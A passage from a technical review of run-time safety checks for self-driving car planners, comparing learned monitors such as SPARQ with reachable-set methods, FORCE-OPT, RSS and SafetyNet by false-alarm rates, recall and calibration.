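Nearly one test plan in five was safety-critical because Chakraborty and colleagues had simulated a perception failure in every scene. In ordinary driving the share is much lower, and precision falls with it, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same:

| Share of unsafe plans | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5% | 72% | 0.4 |
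| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 88 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 880 |

At ten checks a second, the last row corresponds to one unsafe plan about every 17 minutes, which would still be a lot for a good planner. In those 17 minutes, the monitor would raise about 810 false alarms, or 0.8 a second. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 8.1% to about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Two things could make the real number of false alarms smaller. First, the test scenes all contained a missed agent, often near other traffic, and safe plans on an open road are probably easier to recognise. Second, the car could run SPARQ only after the perception monitor has reported a missed agent. The share of unsafe plans would then be much closer to the share in the test, provided the perception monitor rarely raises false alarms.

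The second remedy is unavailable if SPARQ checks every plan, as Chakraborty and colleagues also propose. They write that, without any perception failure, the network filtered out 96% of the base planner's plans that would have led to safety violations. This is a recall, and they give no false-positive rate with it. They repeat the figure on the project page, again without saying how many safe plans the network rejected in the same scenes.

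It is also unclear which plans the 96% covers. The base planner picks the plan with the highest rule score, so when perception works, it should choose a plan that the rules class as unsafe only if its tree contains nothing better. The figure may therefore include many plans that the planner generated but would never have chosen, and some of these, such as driving straight into a visible car, would be easy to reject.

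A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them on the road. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a pedestrian-detection neural network raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. By the paper's calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario. In 100 harder scenarios, the monitor caught 29 of the network's 31 otherwise undetected failures (94%), but with so few failures the true rate could be between about 79% and 99%.

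### When errors come in runs

An average of 0.8 false alarms a second could feel very different to a passenger depending on whether the errors are correlated. If every check were independent of the last, a brief false alarm would occur about every 1.2 seconds. But an error in one cycle probably continues in the next. If each run of false alarms lasted five seconds, there would be about one run a minute, though the monitor would be wrong for the same share of the time as in the independent case.

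A simple filter helps much more if false alarms are independent than if they come in long runs. Suppose the car reacts only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, this happens by chance about once every three minutes ($0.081^3$ is about 1 in 1,900 checks). If they come in five-second runs, the filter removes almost none of the false reactions and only delays each one by 0.2 seconds.

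The same reasoning applies to missed dangers. If its errors were independent, SPARQ would miss the same danger three times in a row in only 0.06% of cases. If the errors lasted as long as the danger, it would miss 8.5% of dangers entirely. Chakraborty and colleagues scored individual plans, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Yu and colleagues tested such a filter on 92 trajectories, 25 of which did not match their stated reason. Without the filter, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, flagged 22 of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 other trajectories. Requiring flags on two consecutive plans, a tenth of a second apart, reduced the wrong flags to 2 but also reduced the correct ones to 15. Requiring three flags in a row left 11 correct and 2 wrong.

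The wrong flags in this test were short-lived. However, the language model's answers are deliberately randomized, so it might have given a different answer even for the same plan if run again. SPARQ always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its errors probably last longer and a filter would remove fewer of them.

Another filter uses two thresholds. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a monitor for social driving rules such as yielding to ambulances, starts the alarm when a safety score falls below the lower threshold and ends it only when the score rises above the upper one. This keeps small fluctuations in the score from switching the alarm on and off, but it also makes false alarms last longer.

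### Counting frames and counting drives

A tester can compute accuracy and recall per frame, meaning each moment at which the monitor outputs safe or unsafe, or per drive. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) did both in *EvoEye* for a learned collision warning on Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA simulator. A frame counted as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. They set the threshold on separate data to give a false-positive rate of 5%. The results below come from 75 motorway drives in which other cars cut in, 25 of which ended in a collision.

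| What counts as a detection | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe frame that the monitor flags | 49% | 22% |
| A collision drive with at least one flagged frame | 100% | 37% |
| A collision drive with three flagged frames in a row | 100% | 39% |

The monitor misses half of the unsafe frames but detects every collision. The second result seems more relevant because one early alarm can be enough to prevent a crash.

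But counting by drive also gives the monitor many chances to be right by accident. A precision of 37% with 25 correct detections means that it raised at least one alarm in 67 drives, including 42 of the 50 safe ones. The safe drives lasted only about 22 seconds on average. A monitor that always fired would also have a recall of 100%, with a precision of 33%. Requiring three frames in a row for an alarm only lowers the number of safe drives with a false alarm from 42 to 39.

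The errors also appear to be correlated. The monitor flagged about 7% of safe frames, as calculated from the published frame counts. An average drive has more than 400 frames, so if the errors were independent, practically every safe drive would contain a false alarm, but eight had none.

Cheng, Briand and Xie noticed the problem of accidental detections in another monitor, which applied fixed rules for safe distances. It raised alarms in 3 of the 25 drives with collisions, but only on frames labelled safe, so its frame recall was zero. They conclude that their own monitor's detections are genuine because its frame recall is much higher and the results barely change when they require three frames. This is reasonable evidence that the monitor responds to danger, but it also raised alarms in 42 safe drives, so at this threshold it would interrupt normal driving far too often. At a stricter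 threshold, meant to give a false-positive rate of 1%, it still flagged 30 safe drives and detected 21 of the 25 collisions.

### How early the alarm comes

Neither way of counting measures whether an alarm leaves time to act. Chen and colleagues use a measure called *temporal recall* for their learned safety values, which they tested on humanoid robots:

$$r_{\text{temp}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(0,\;t_{\text{unsafe}}-\hat{t}_{\text{unsafe}})}{t_{\text{unsafe}}-t_0}\right]$$

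Here $t_0$ is the start of a run, $t_{\text{unsafe}}$ is when the robot first violates a safety limit, and $\hat{t}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is when the first warning comes. If the warning comes one second into the run and the violation four seconds into it, the score is $3/4=0.75$. A warning that comes after the violation scores zero.

The λ-Reachability method learns from many steps of a run at once, while the older baseline uses one-step backups. In simulated walking on flat ground, temporal recall was 99.98% for λ-Reachability and 22% for the baseline. When people threw balls at a real robot, the scores were 74% and 14%. The gap supports the earlier point that one-step backups spread information about a collision too slowly.

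Temporal recall has two drawbacks for driving. It measures warning time as a fraction of the run, not in seconds, so a warning one second before a crash in a two-second run scores 0.5, the same as a warning five seconds before a crash in a ten-second run. A perfect score is also realistic only if the danger exists from the start of the run. Chen and colleagues disturbed the robot at the start of each run, but a pedestrian may not decide to cross until the third second.

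A more serious problem is that a monitor that warns all the time gets perfect temporal recall. Chen and colleagues also report a "false positive rate", which they define as the share of states leading to a violation that the network rates as safe. In this report's terms, that is a false-negative rate. It was 31% on the real robot with the balls, and constant warnings would reduce it to zero. Their results tables don't include a rate of false alarms in the usual sense, but they do include the average error of the safety value, which would rise if the network always predicted danger.

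On the motorway drives in *EvoEye*, the median lead time from the first alarm to the collision was 4.2 seconds. Frames more than three seconds before a collision are labelled safe, so at least half of these first alarms count as false alarms. Some may have been good early warnings, but others may have been accidental, since most safe drives also had alarms.

*BATON* (2026) avoids these ambiguities by fixing the number of false alarms per hour and measuring recall and lead time together. The benchmark covers a different task, predicting when control will pass between a human driver and an automated system. On the easiest of its three tests, the best model at one false alarm an hour caught 28% of the handovers, and only 12% at least three seconds ahead. By comparison, 0.8 false alarms a second would be about 2,900 an hour. Developers of plan monitors could report results in the same format,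 setting the minimum lead time to the time the fallback needs.

### The effect on the whole system

Precision and recall treat all errors of the same kind as equal. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose comparing how the complete system performs with and without the monitor. They use two sums of future rewards, one for safety and one for the mission, much like the separate risk and task values in CIMRL. From these they calculate three measures:

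- *Safety gain* is the average increase in the safety sum when the monitor is added.
- *Residual hazard* is the average amount by which the safety sum with the monitor still falls short of what perfect perception would achieve.
- *Availability cost* is the average loss in the mission sum caused by the monitor.

Recall and the false-positive rate are special cases of safety gain and availability cost. If each missed error lowers the safety score by one point and each false alarm lowers the mission score by one point, recall equals safety gain divided by the share of outputs that are errors, and the false-positive rate equals availability cost divided by the share that are correct.

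Guerin and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring matters by running one CARLA scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. In the scene, a car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if objects appear more suddenly than is plausible.

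| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first row corresponds to a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of about 9%, close to SPARQ's 8.1%. The second row describes the same monitor in the same runs. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and it prevented only half of these accidents. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

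That stopping rule is harsher than anything a carmaker would use, and the safety gain is uncertain because the test included only about eight accidents. Some of them may have been prevented by luck, if a false alarm had already stopped the car before the pedestrian appeared. The comparison still shows that the time lost at a given false-positive rate depends on how the car responds to an alarm. At the same rate, a car that slows slightly and continues would lose far less time.

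A calculation based only on recall would also leave out the harm false alarms can do to safety. In another of their tests, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor rejects sites that look dangerous. When the monitor wrongly rejects a good site, the drone may have to use a worse one or open its parachute wherever it is. Because of this, the safety gain was sometimes negative.

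Testing SPARQ this way would mean driving each scene twice in closed loop, with and without the check, and comparing collisions and progress. The nuPlan study contains no such test, and NVIDIA's abstract does not define the safety and performance it compares. The result would depend heavily on the replacement plans. When SPARQ wrongly rejects a plan, the false alarm does little harm if the car switches to another plan that is nearly as good. Even 0.8 false alarms a second might then be tolerable, provided the car didn't swerve back and forth between plans. The same rate would make the car unusable if the only plan left were a full stop.

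## Checks that compute where other road users could be

The main alternative to a learned score is a geometric calculation. A program computes each road user's *reachable set*, which is all the positions that road user could occupy at a given time. It rejects the candidate plan if the ego would be inside one of these sets at that time. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), the area the ego covers must not overlap the area any other vehicle could cover.

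Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². After one second it could be anywhere along 4 m of road, after two seconds along 16 m, and after three along more than 35 m. Steering widens this set of possible positions sideways. In dense traffic, such sets soon cover all the space the ego vehicle could move into, so most checks use limits on what other road users are assumed to do. The checks below differ mainly in those limits.

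### What an approval guarantees

If the sets contain every movement the others can make, a plan that stays outside them cannot end in a collision. The guarantee covers only the length of the plan, so the car also needs a way to stay safe afterwards. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) addresses this with a planner for streets where road users may be hidden from view. The car follows a new "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever the others go within their sets. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it found one step earlier, so a car that starts with a safe fallback always has one.

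This argument holds only if the computed sets are exact or too large. In practice, the planner shrinks them by assuming that others obey traffic rules, so the guarantee no longer covers a driver who runs a red light. *SanDRA* (2025) checks driving decisions made by a language model. It uses the most likely movement of other vehicles to check traffic rules such as safe following distances, and conservative reachable sets to rule out collisions.

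### SPARQ's three baselines

Chakraborty and colleagues compared SPARQ with three checks from this family. Two of them compute a *forward reachable tube*, which combines the reachable sets for all times up to a fixed horizon. They reject a plan if it enters the missed agent's tube.

The 4D version models the missed agent's position, heading and speed, and allows it to steer and accelerate within limits. The 3D version keeps the speed constant, so its tube is smaller. Both use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate a value function. The tube is the region where that function is negative. Even these baselines are therefore partly learned, and an error in the network can put the edge of the tube in the wrong place.

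A tube does not record when a road user could reach each place. Suppose the ego will clear a junction within one second, and a missed car could get there only after three. Sets computed for the same moment would not overlap, but the junction lies inside the tube, so the check rejects the plan. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tubes more cautious than necessary.

The third baseline is a two-player game in which the ego and the missed agent both steer towards a collision. It computes all starting situations from which they could collide within three seconds. It doesn't use the candidate plan, so two plans that start from the same situation get the same verdict, even if one brakes and the other drives straight on. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the game can't serve as a monitor for a candidate plan. They also describe the states it flags as certain to lead to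 a collision, but this is true only if both vehicles steer towards one.

### The claim to win on all metrics

The results for safety-critical plans contradict the claim in the introduction to the experiments that SPARQ outperforms the reachability baseline "on all metrics". The last two columns of the table can be calculated from recall and precision.

| Check | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 100 safety-critical plans | False alarms, per 100 safety-critical plans |
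|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 0.92 | 0.72 | 8 | 36 |
| Reachable tube, 3D | 0.92 | 0.35 | 8 | 171 |
| Reachable tube, 4D | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1 | 231 |
| Two-player game | 0.94 | 0.23 | 6 | 315 |

The 4D tube and the game both have higher recall than SPARQ, and the 3D tube has the same recall. All three baselines are also faster because they use values computed in advance. SPARQ has clearly higher precision and does better on all four measures when they are averaged over the classes. The weaker claim in the discussion of the results, that SPARQ equals or beats the baselines on almost all metrics, is more accurate than the claim in the introduction.

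The choice between SPARQ and the 4D tube depends on how common unsafe plans are. In this test, for every 100 safety-critical plans, the tube catches seven more than SPARQ and raises 195 more false alarms, or about 28 for each extra catch. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier threshold example, the tube is the better choice. But roughly 18% of the test plans were safety-critical. If only 1% were and the error rates stayed the same, the tube would raise more than 600 extra false alarms for each extra catch, and SPARQ would be far better.

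The game has little value in either case. Its precision on this test is 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for a monitor that flags every plan.

### Why the comparison is uneven

Chakraborty and colleagues computed the labels with the simpler vehicle model from their trajectory generator, while the baselines use a unicycle model, which can move only in the direction it is facing. The simpler model has fewer restrictions and can reach more places, so a tube computed with the unicycle model can leave out a collision that the labels contain. The researchers say this is why the baselines missed some dangerous plans despite being so cautious, and why the game, which applies the unicycle model to both vehicles, missed more than the 4D tube. The unicycle model also suits a car better than a pedestrian, who can step sideways.

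Another likely reason is that the baselines consider only the missed agent. A plan that avoids that agent but hits a visible car is safety-critical under the rule program, yet it never enters the agent's tube. Computing a tube for every road user would fix this and raise recall, but it would also add false alarms.

The labels also favour SPARQ on precision. They come from a single forecast in which vehicles keep to their lanes. If a plan is safe under that forecast but would end in a collision if the missed car changed lanes, a reachable-tube check correctly flags it, but the test counts a false alarm. SPARQ was trained on labels made with the same forecast, so its precision of 0.72 shows that it imitates the rule program, as it was trained to do, much better than a reachable tube does. A fairer test would score all the checks against what happened in recorded driving.

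### FORCE-OPT's smallest covering area

Much of the same team moved closer to such a test with FORCE-OPT, released in July 2025 and published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in March 2026. They noted that worst-case sets include absurd behaviour, such as a car that waits at a red light and then suddenly drives through it. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore take the reachable sets from a trajectory predictor, which has learned from recordings what drivers usually do.

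For each future time step, the predictor outputs several possible movements, called *modes*. Mode $i$ has a probability $p_i$, a most likely position, and a spread $\sigma_{i,1}$ and $\sigma_{i,2}$ along two axes. FORCE-OPT draws an ellipse around each position and chooses the ellipse sizes $c_i$ so that the total area is as small as possible while the ellipses contain at least a share $\tau$ of the probability:

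$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K}\ \sum_i \pi\,\sigma_{i,1}\sigma_{i,2}\,c_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i p_i\,(1-e^{-c_i/2})\ge\tau$$

Suppose a car will go straight on with probability 0.9 and turn right with probability 0.1, each mode has a standard deviation of 1 m in every direction, and $\tau=0.95$. Ellipses that contain 95% of each mode have a total area of 37.6 m². The solution with the smallest total area contains 97% of the first mode and 75% of the second, and covers 31.2 m². A computer can find this solution quickly because the problem is *convex*, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

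The formula can leave out an unlikely manoeuvre, a drawback the paper does not discuss. If the turn has a probability of only 0.02, the optimal solution covers only the straight path. The later calibration can't restore the turn, because it multiplies the size of each ellipse and the turn's ellipse has size zero. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend a $\tau$ very close to 1, which reduces the problem. With two equally spread modes, FORCE-OPT drops the less likely one if its probability is below 2.5% at $\tau=0.95$ or below 0.5% at $\tau=0.99$.

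### Conformal calibration

The ellipses are only as accurate as the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty, which neural networks often underestimate. *Conformal prediction* corrects this using examples whose outcome is known. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple form of it. Suppose a predictor has made 99 predictions, and the 95th smallest of its 99 errors is 1.8 m. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will be at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 95%. The program draws a circle with that radius around each new prediction. This works for any predictor, but an inaccurate one produces large circles.

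FORCE-OPT measures the error as a factor instead of a distance. For each of 35,220 calibration examples, it calculates how much larger the ellipses would have to be to contain the road user's true position. It then enlarges all future ellipses by the factor that was sufficient in 95% of the examples. With five modes, the ellipses' area had to grow by a factor of 1.9 at the first time step and 32 at the sixth, so the uncorrected predictor was far too confident about the later time steps.

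Predicting more modes reduces the correction. With a single mode, the factor at the sixth step was 53. If the only mode predicts that a car goes straight, the ellipse has to stretch far enough to cover cars that turn. A second mode for the turn is already close to those cars, so the ellipses need less stretching.

FORCE-OPT calibrates each time step separately, so its 95% applies to a single step, and the chance that a road user leaves the ellipses at one or more of six steps could be as high as 30%. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this by dividing the permitted failure rate among the steps. For six steps and an overall rate of 5%, each circle may miss the road user's position in only 0.8% of cases, which makes the circles larger. The percentage is also an average over all road users, so a method could reach it while failing mostly on the few who drive erratically. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based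 Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set contains a future position with the chosen probability but need not resemble the full reachable set.

In the Singapore test, FORCE-OPT's ellipses contained only 89.95% of the true trajectories. If this is a percentage of whole trajectories, as its definition suggests, calibrating each step separately can explain the shortfall. If it is a percentage of single positions, the test examples must have differed from the calibration examples, because chance variation in a calibration set of this size is less than one percentage point. The guarantee printed in the paper also has a minus sign that should be a plus, since with the minus a smaller calibration set would give a stronger guarantee.

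### When the predictor starts to fail

Calibration works only while traffic resembles the calibration data. FORCE-OPT offers optional confidence tracking for traffic that doesn't. It compares two versions of the forecast, the calibrated one ($\beta=1$) and one with ellipses 3.3 times as large ($\beta=0.3$), and initially assigns them equal probability. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the version under which the observed position was more likely.

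Suppose the calibrated spread is 1 m and a cyclist is 3 m from the predicted position. This error is seven times as likely under the wide version as under the calibrated one, so the program lowers the probability of the calibrated version from 50% to 12.5%. The average $\beta$ falls from 0.65 to 0.39, so the program makes the ellipses 2.6 times as large as the calibrated ones.

Two of the variants switch to a more cautious calculation when the average falls below 0.75. One covers any movement within the predictor's plausible range of steering and acceleration, and the other covers any movement within fixed physical limits. Taken literally, the published settings put every new road user below that threshold, because the average starts at 0.65. The check would therefore use the cautious calculation for a pedestrian who has just come into view until her behaviour had matched the forecast, which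 is sensible but uses the slowest calculation.

### Artificial collisions in nuScenes

Chakraborty and colleagues tested FORCE-OPT on the Boston and Singapore drives in nuScenes. All of this driving was safe, so they had to create unsafe plans. Their program finds a place where the ego's path comes close to another road user's. For example, if the other road user passes this point after 3 seconds and the ego after 4, the program calculates a new plan that brings the ego there after 3 seconds too. The new plan has to start from the ego's real position and speed and stay within the limits of a simple vehicle model.

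This gives better labels than a forecast, because the other car's movement is real. But in every artificial collision, the ego drives into someone who is behaving as people did in the recordings. The test therefore includes no collisions caused by another driver responding to the ego's altered plan, and it may include few in which someone swerves or runs a red light. Worst-case sets are most useful in those cases.

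### Results in Singapore and Boston

The predictor was trained only on data from Singapore, so the Boston results show how well the checks work in an unfamiliar city. In the table, "false alarms" are the share of safe cases that a check flagged, and "misses" are the share of artificial collisions that it passed.

| Check | Singapore: false alarms | Singapore: misses | Boston: false alarms | Boston: misses |
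|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor without calibration | 1.19% | 33.33% | 1.18% | 51.85% |
| Method of Lindemann and colleagues | 31.12% | 0% | 36.38% | 9.26% |
| FORCE-OPT | 8.62% | 3.03% | 5.22% | 12.96% |
| FORCE-OPT with belief update | 15.57% | 0% | 9.16% | 7.41% |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to predicted limits | 13.35% | 0% | 9.85% | 3.70% |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to worst-case sets | 24.43% | 0% | 21.15% | 0% |
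| Worst-case sets only | 43.73% | 0% | 45.42% | 0% |

The false-alarm rates are good evidence for data-driven sets. Worst-case sets flagged more than 40% of the safe cases, which would make a car almost undrivable, while FORCE-OPT flagged fewer than 10%. Lindemann and colleagues' method, which uses only the most likely mode, raised several times as many false alarms as FORCE-OPT in both cities.

The evidence on misses is much weaker because the test contained few unsafe plans. The published miss percentages for Singapore all fit a total of 33 cases (3.03% is 1 of 33 and 33.33% is 11), and those for Boston fit a total of 54 (12.96% is 7 of 54 and 51.85% is 28). These totals are inferred from the percentages, and multiples such as 66 and 108 would also fit.

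If the totals are 33 and 54, a check with no misses could still have a true miss rate of up to about 9% in Singapore and 5% in Boston, at 95% confidence. Even these limits assume independent cases, and several cases may come from the same encounter because Chakraborty and colleagues counted single frames. FORCE-OPT missed 1 of 33 cases in Singapore and 7 of 54 in Boston. A rise at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time if the true rates were equal, though the unfamiliar city may also explain it.

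Chakraborty and colleagues rank the checks by the average of the two error rates. FORCE-OPT has the lowest average in Singapore, at 5.83%, and the variant that switches to predicted limits has the lowest in Boston, at 6.77%. The average gives missed collisions and false alarms equal weight, so a carmaker would probably prefer a more cautious variant than the top-ranked one.

The worst-case sets were supposed to include everything a vehicle can do, but real road users also left these sets in about 0.5% of cases in both cities. Perhaps some drivers exceeded the assumed limits on steering and acceleration, or the recorded positions contained errors. Either way, zero misses in this test do not amount to the theoretical guarantee.

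### Calibrating the verdict instead of the position

A designer can also apply conformal prediction directly to the rate at which the monitor misses unsafe plans. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, for a monitor whose input is a camera image with the plan drawn onto it. They set the alarm threshold using only examples of unsafe plans, with a permitted miss rate of 10%, and gave more weight to examples that resembled the current scene.

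In the CARLA simulator, two vision-language models flagged 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe plans without calibration, and 89.6% and 88.4% with it, close to the target. When Marques and colleagues used one threshold for safe and unsafe plans together, the rates were 70.9% and 66.7%. Most examples were safe, so a threshold could be right for 90% of all plans and still miss many unsafe ones. Any method that calibrates an average over all road users, including FORCE-OPT, could have the same problem.

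Their test had 2,489 unsafe frames, far more than the FORCE-OPT test seems to have had. But the frames came from at most a few dozen scenarios, so many of them show the same danger. The higher recall also came with many false alarms, on 51.8% and 44.5% of safe plans, which is about as many as worst-case reachable sets raise. Calibration can set a monitor's miss rate but can't improve its ability to distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones.

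### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another way to avoid overly large sets is to define by rule which mistakes by other road users the ego must be able to handle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed RSS at Mobileye for this purpose. Their starting example is a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so no check can demand absolute safety. RSS instead requires the ego never to cause an accident and to be able to compensate for "reasonable" mistakes by others.

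For a car that follows another, the worst reasonable case is that the one in front brakes as hard as a car can, at $b_{\max}$. The ego speeds up at $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more. If the ego drives at $v$ and the car in front at $v_f$, the gap must be at least

$$d=v\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$ m/s², $b_{\min}=4$ m/s² and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the gap must be about 40 m. If the designers assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², about 32 m is enough. The formula can't determine which assumption is right, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to discussions with regulators.

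They chose fixed rules because testing can't prove that a car is safe enough. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and they want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that level of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and every software change would require a new test. They also prove that a car that averages one accident in $N$ hours has at least a 13% chance of completing $N$ hours without any, though the exact figure is close to 37%.

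A proof, by contrast, covers every case that its assumptions allow. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car followed the RSS rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. The proof applies to a model of how cars move, and real cars can differ from it. For example, a car on ice does not brake at $b_{\min}$. The paper therefore also tests how well the model agrees with a driving simulation.

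RSS's emphasis on responsibility limits its usefulness as a run-time monitor. A plan can obey RSS and still end in a collision that would be another driver's fault, and the passengers would want the monitor to reject that plan if a safer one existed. The rules also don't have to replace a learned value, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combine them with a Q-function that rates manoeuvres such as following or overtaking a particular car.

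### SafetyNet's fallback layer

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, added a simpler set of fixed rules to a learned planner at Toyota's self-driving division, Woven Planet. The planner had learned from 300 hours of human driving. Before the car follows a plan, the fallback layer checks three things:

- *Feasibility*: whether acceleration, curvature and steering stay within limits measured on the real vehicle.
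- *Legality*: whether the plan runs a red light or a stop sign, ignores right of way or leaves the road.
- *Collision*: whether the plan overlaps the predicted position of another road user or gets too close to one in distance or time.

If any check fails, the layer generates alternatives that keep the speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to them and chooses the passing plan closest to the rejected one. This keeps the driving smooth, but the chosen plan will often only just pass, so a small error in the predicted positions can matter.

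The closed-loop simulation used recorded traffic in which the other vehicles could brake for the ego but not steer around it.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too slowly | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions and made harsh braking much rarer, but the car drove too slowly 29.5% more often. Simple rules worked so well partly because many of the planner's errors were crude, such as cutting corners and treating a bus as if it were the size of a car. The planner also had a high collision rate without the layer, at 91.5 per 1,000 miles, so a better planner would gain less from the layer.

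The layer still misses a few of the planner's errors, mostly because it doesn't limit how close the car may get to lane boundaries and doesn't fully allow for errors in the predicted positions. In one simulated case, an approved plan had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming car suddenly changed speed. The fallback plan then failed to keep a comfortable lateral distance.

Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for more than 150 miles in San Francisco with a safety driver, and the fallback layer was in control 7.9% of the time. At its collision rate in simulation, the car would average about 0.7 collisions in 150 miles, so even a collision-free drive of that length would be weak evidence of how safe the system is.

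### What each check must assume

An approval from any of these checks depends on an assumption about how other people will move.

| Check | Assumption about others | An approved plan can still end in a collision if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reachable sets | They stay within physical limits | the limits or the vehicle model are wrong |
| Sets limited by traffic rules | They also obey the rules | someone runs a red light |
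| FORCE-OPT | They behave as in the calibration data | someone does something rare or new |
| RSS | Their mistakes stay within the agreed limits | someone brakes or swerves harder than that |
| SafetyNet | They move roughly as predicted | someone suddenly changes speed |
| SPARQ | Vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians keep their speed | they don't, or the network misjudges the plan |

The assumptions near the top of the table are the safest and cause the most false alarms. Failures of the fixed checks are easier to diagnose after an accident because engineers can look up which assumption failed, whereas with SPARQ they would first have to determine whether the forecast or the network was at fault.

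If a perception monitor reports a missed agent, a program can add it to the input of any of these checks. However, FORCE-OPT's predictor relies on a road user's recent movements, and the car has no record of these for someone it has only just noticed. A worst-case set needs only the current position, heading and speed, and the monitor's message supplies all three unless the missed agent is standing still and so has no direction of travel.

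## When a learned score is wrong in use

A learned score can fail because its assumptions about other road users are wrong. It can also fail because the scene, the plan or a message from another component differs from its training examples, and the output looks no different when that happens.

### Unfamiliar streets and driving habits

Training constrains a network's output only near the examples it learned from. SPARQ's training examples and test recordings all come from Las Vegas, so its 90% accuracy has been shown only for that city. Chakraborty and colleagues leave other places and driving habits to future work.

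A new city could make the score wrong in two ways. The network might misjudge a road layout that was rare in training, such as a roundabout, and so depart from the rule program it imitates. The rule program's own forecast might also be less accurate there, for instance if local drivers often ignore lane markings, and then even a perfect copy would be wrong. Retraining on local recordings would correct only the network's mistakes, but it would need no hand labelling, because the rule program supplies the labels. nuPlan also contains drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, so a first test would need no new recordings. The same team's FORCE-OPT missed a larger share of collisions in Boston than in Singapore, where its predictor was trained, though the comparison rests on few cases.

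### REDOUBT's checks on the scene and the plan

An extra check can detect unfamiliar scenes so that the car relies less on the learned score in them. *REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, combines such a check with a check on the planned trajectory and attaches both to four learned planners.

The scene check uses the planner's own encoding of the scene, a list of numbers that the planner's first layers compute. A second network learns a *flow*, a gradual transformation that carries random points from a simple distribution $p_0$ to the encodings of the training scenes. For a new scene with encoding $z_1$, the program runs the flow backwards to a starting point $z_0$ and computes

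$$\log p(z_1)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1 \nabla\cdot u_t(z_t)\,dt$$

Here $u_t$ is the velocity of the flow, and the integral corrects for how much the flow spreads out the points. A low result means few training scenes had similar encodings.

For the plan check, another network estimates the chance that the plan will cause a collision or take the car off the road. Its training labels come from the distance between planned paths and obstacles, so it needs no recorded crashes. Both checks also use the planner's confidence. The printed formula adds this confidence to the estimated collision risk, which would make a confident planner look more dangerous. The program probably subtracts it, since including confidence improved the results.

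Wang and colleagues trained the planners on the more common half of nuPlan's 73 scene types, which makes up 95% of the data, and treated the rest as unfamiliar. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, a scene check set to accept 95% of familiar scenes also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 74% for the best older method. If 5% of scenes on the road were unfamiliar, the check would raise about 48 false flags and 19 correct ones per 1,000 scenes. The plan check, when set to catch 95% of collisions, flagged 58% of collision-free scenes. Both checks improve on earlier ones, but using either alone to trigger a fallback would stop the car constantly.

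The paper reports a headline recall of 90.5% for the two checks together, but it counts every scene of a rare type as unsafe, even if the planner drives through it without trouble. Only 1.2 of those percentage points come from familiar scenes in which the planner made a mistake. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the combined checks. Rare scene types are also only a proxy for a new city, where even the ordinary scenes differ.

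For SPARQ, a similar check should use SPARQ's own encoding instead of the planner's, because a scene can resemble the planner's training data but not SPARQ's. SPARQ also takes the plan as input, and the plan's shape may differ from those in SPARQ's training data even if the road is familiar.

### Recalibrating from prediction errors

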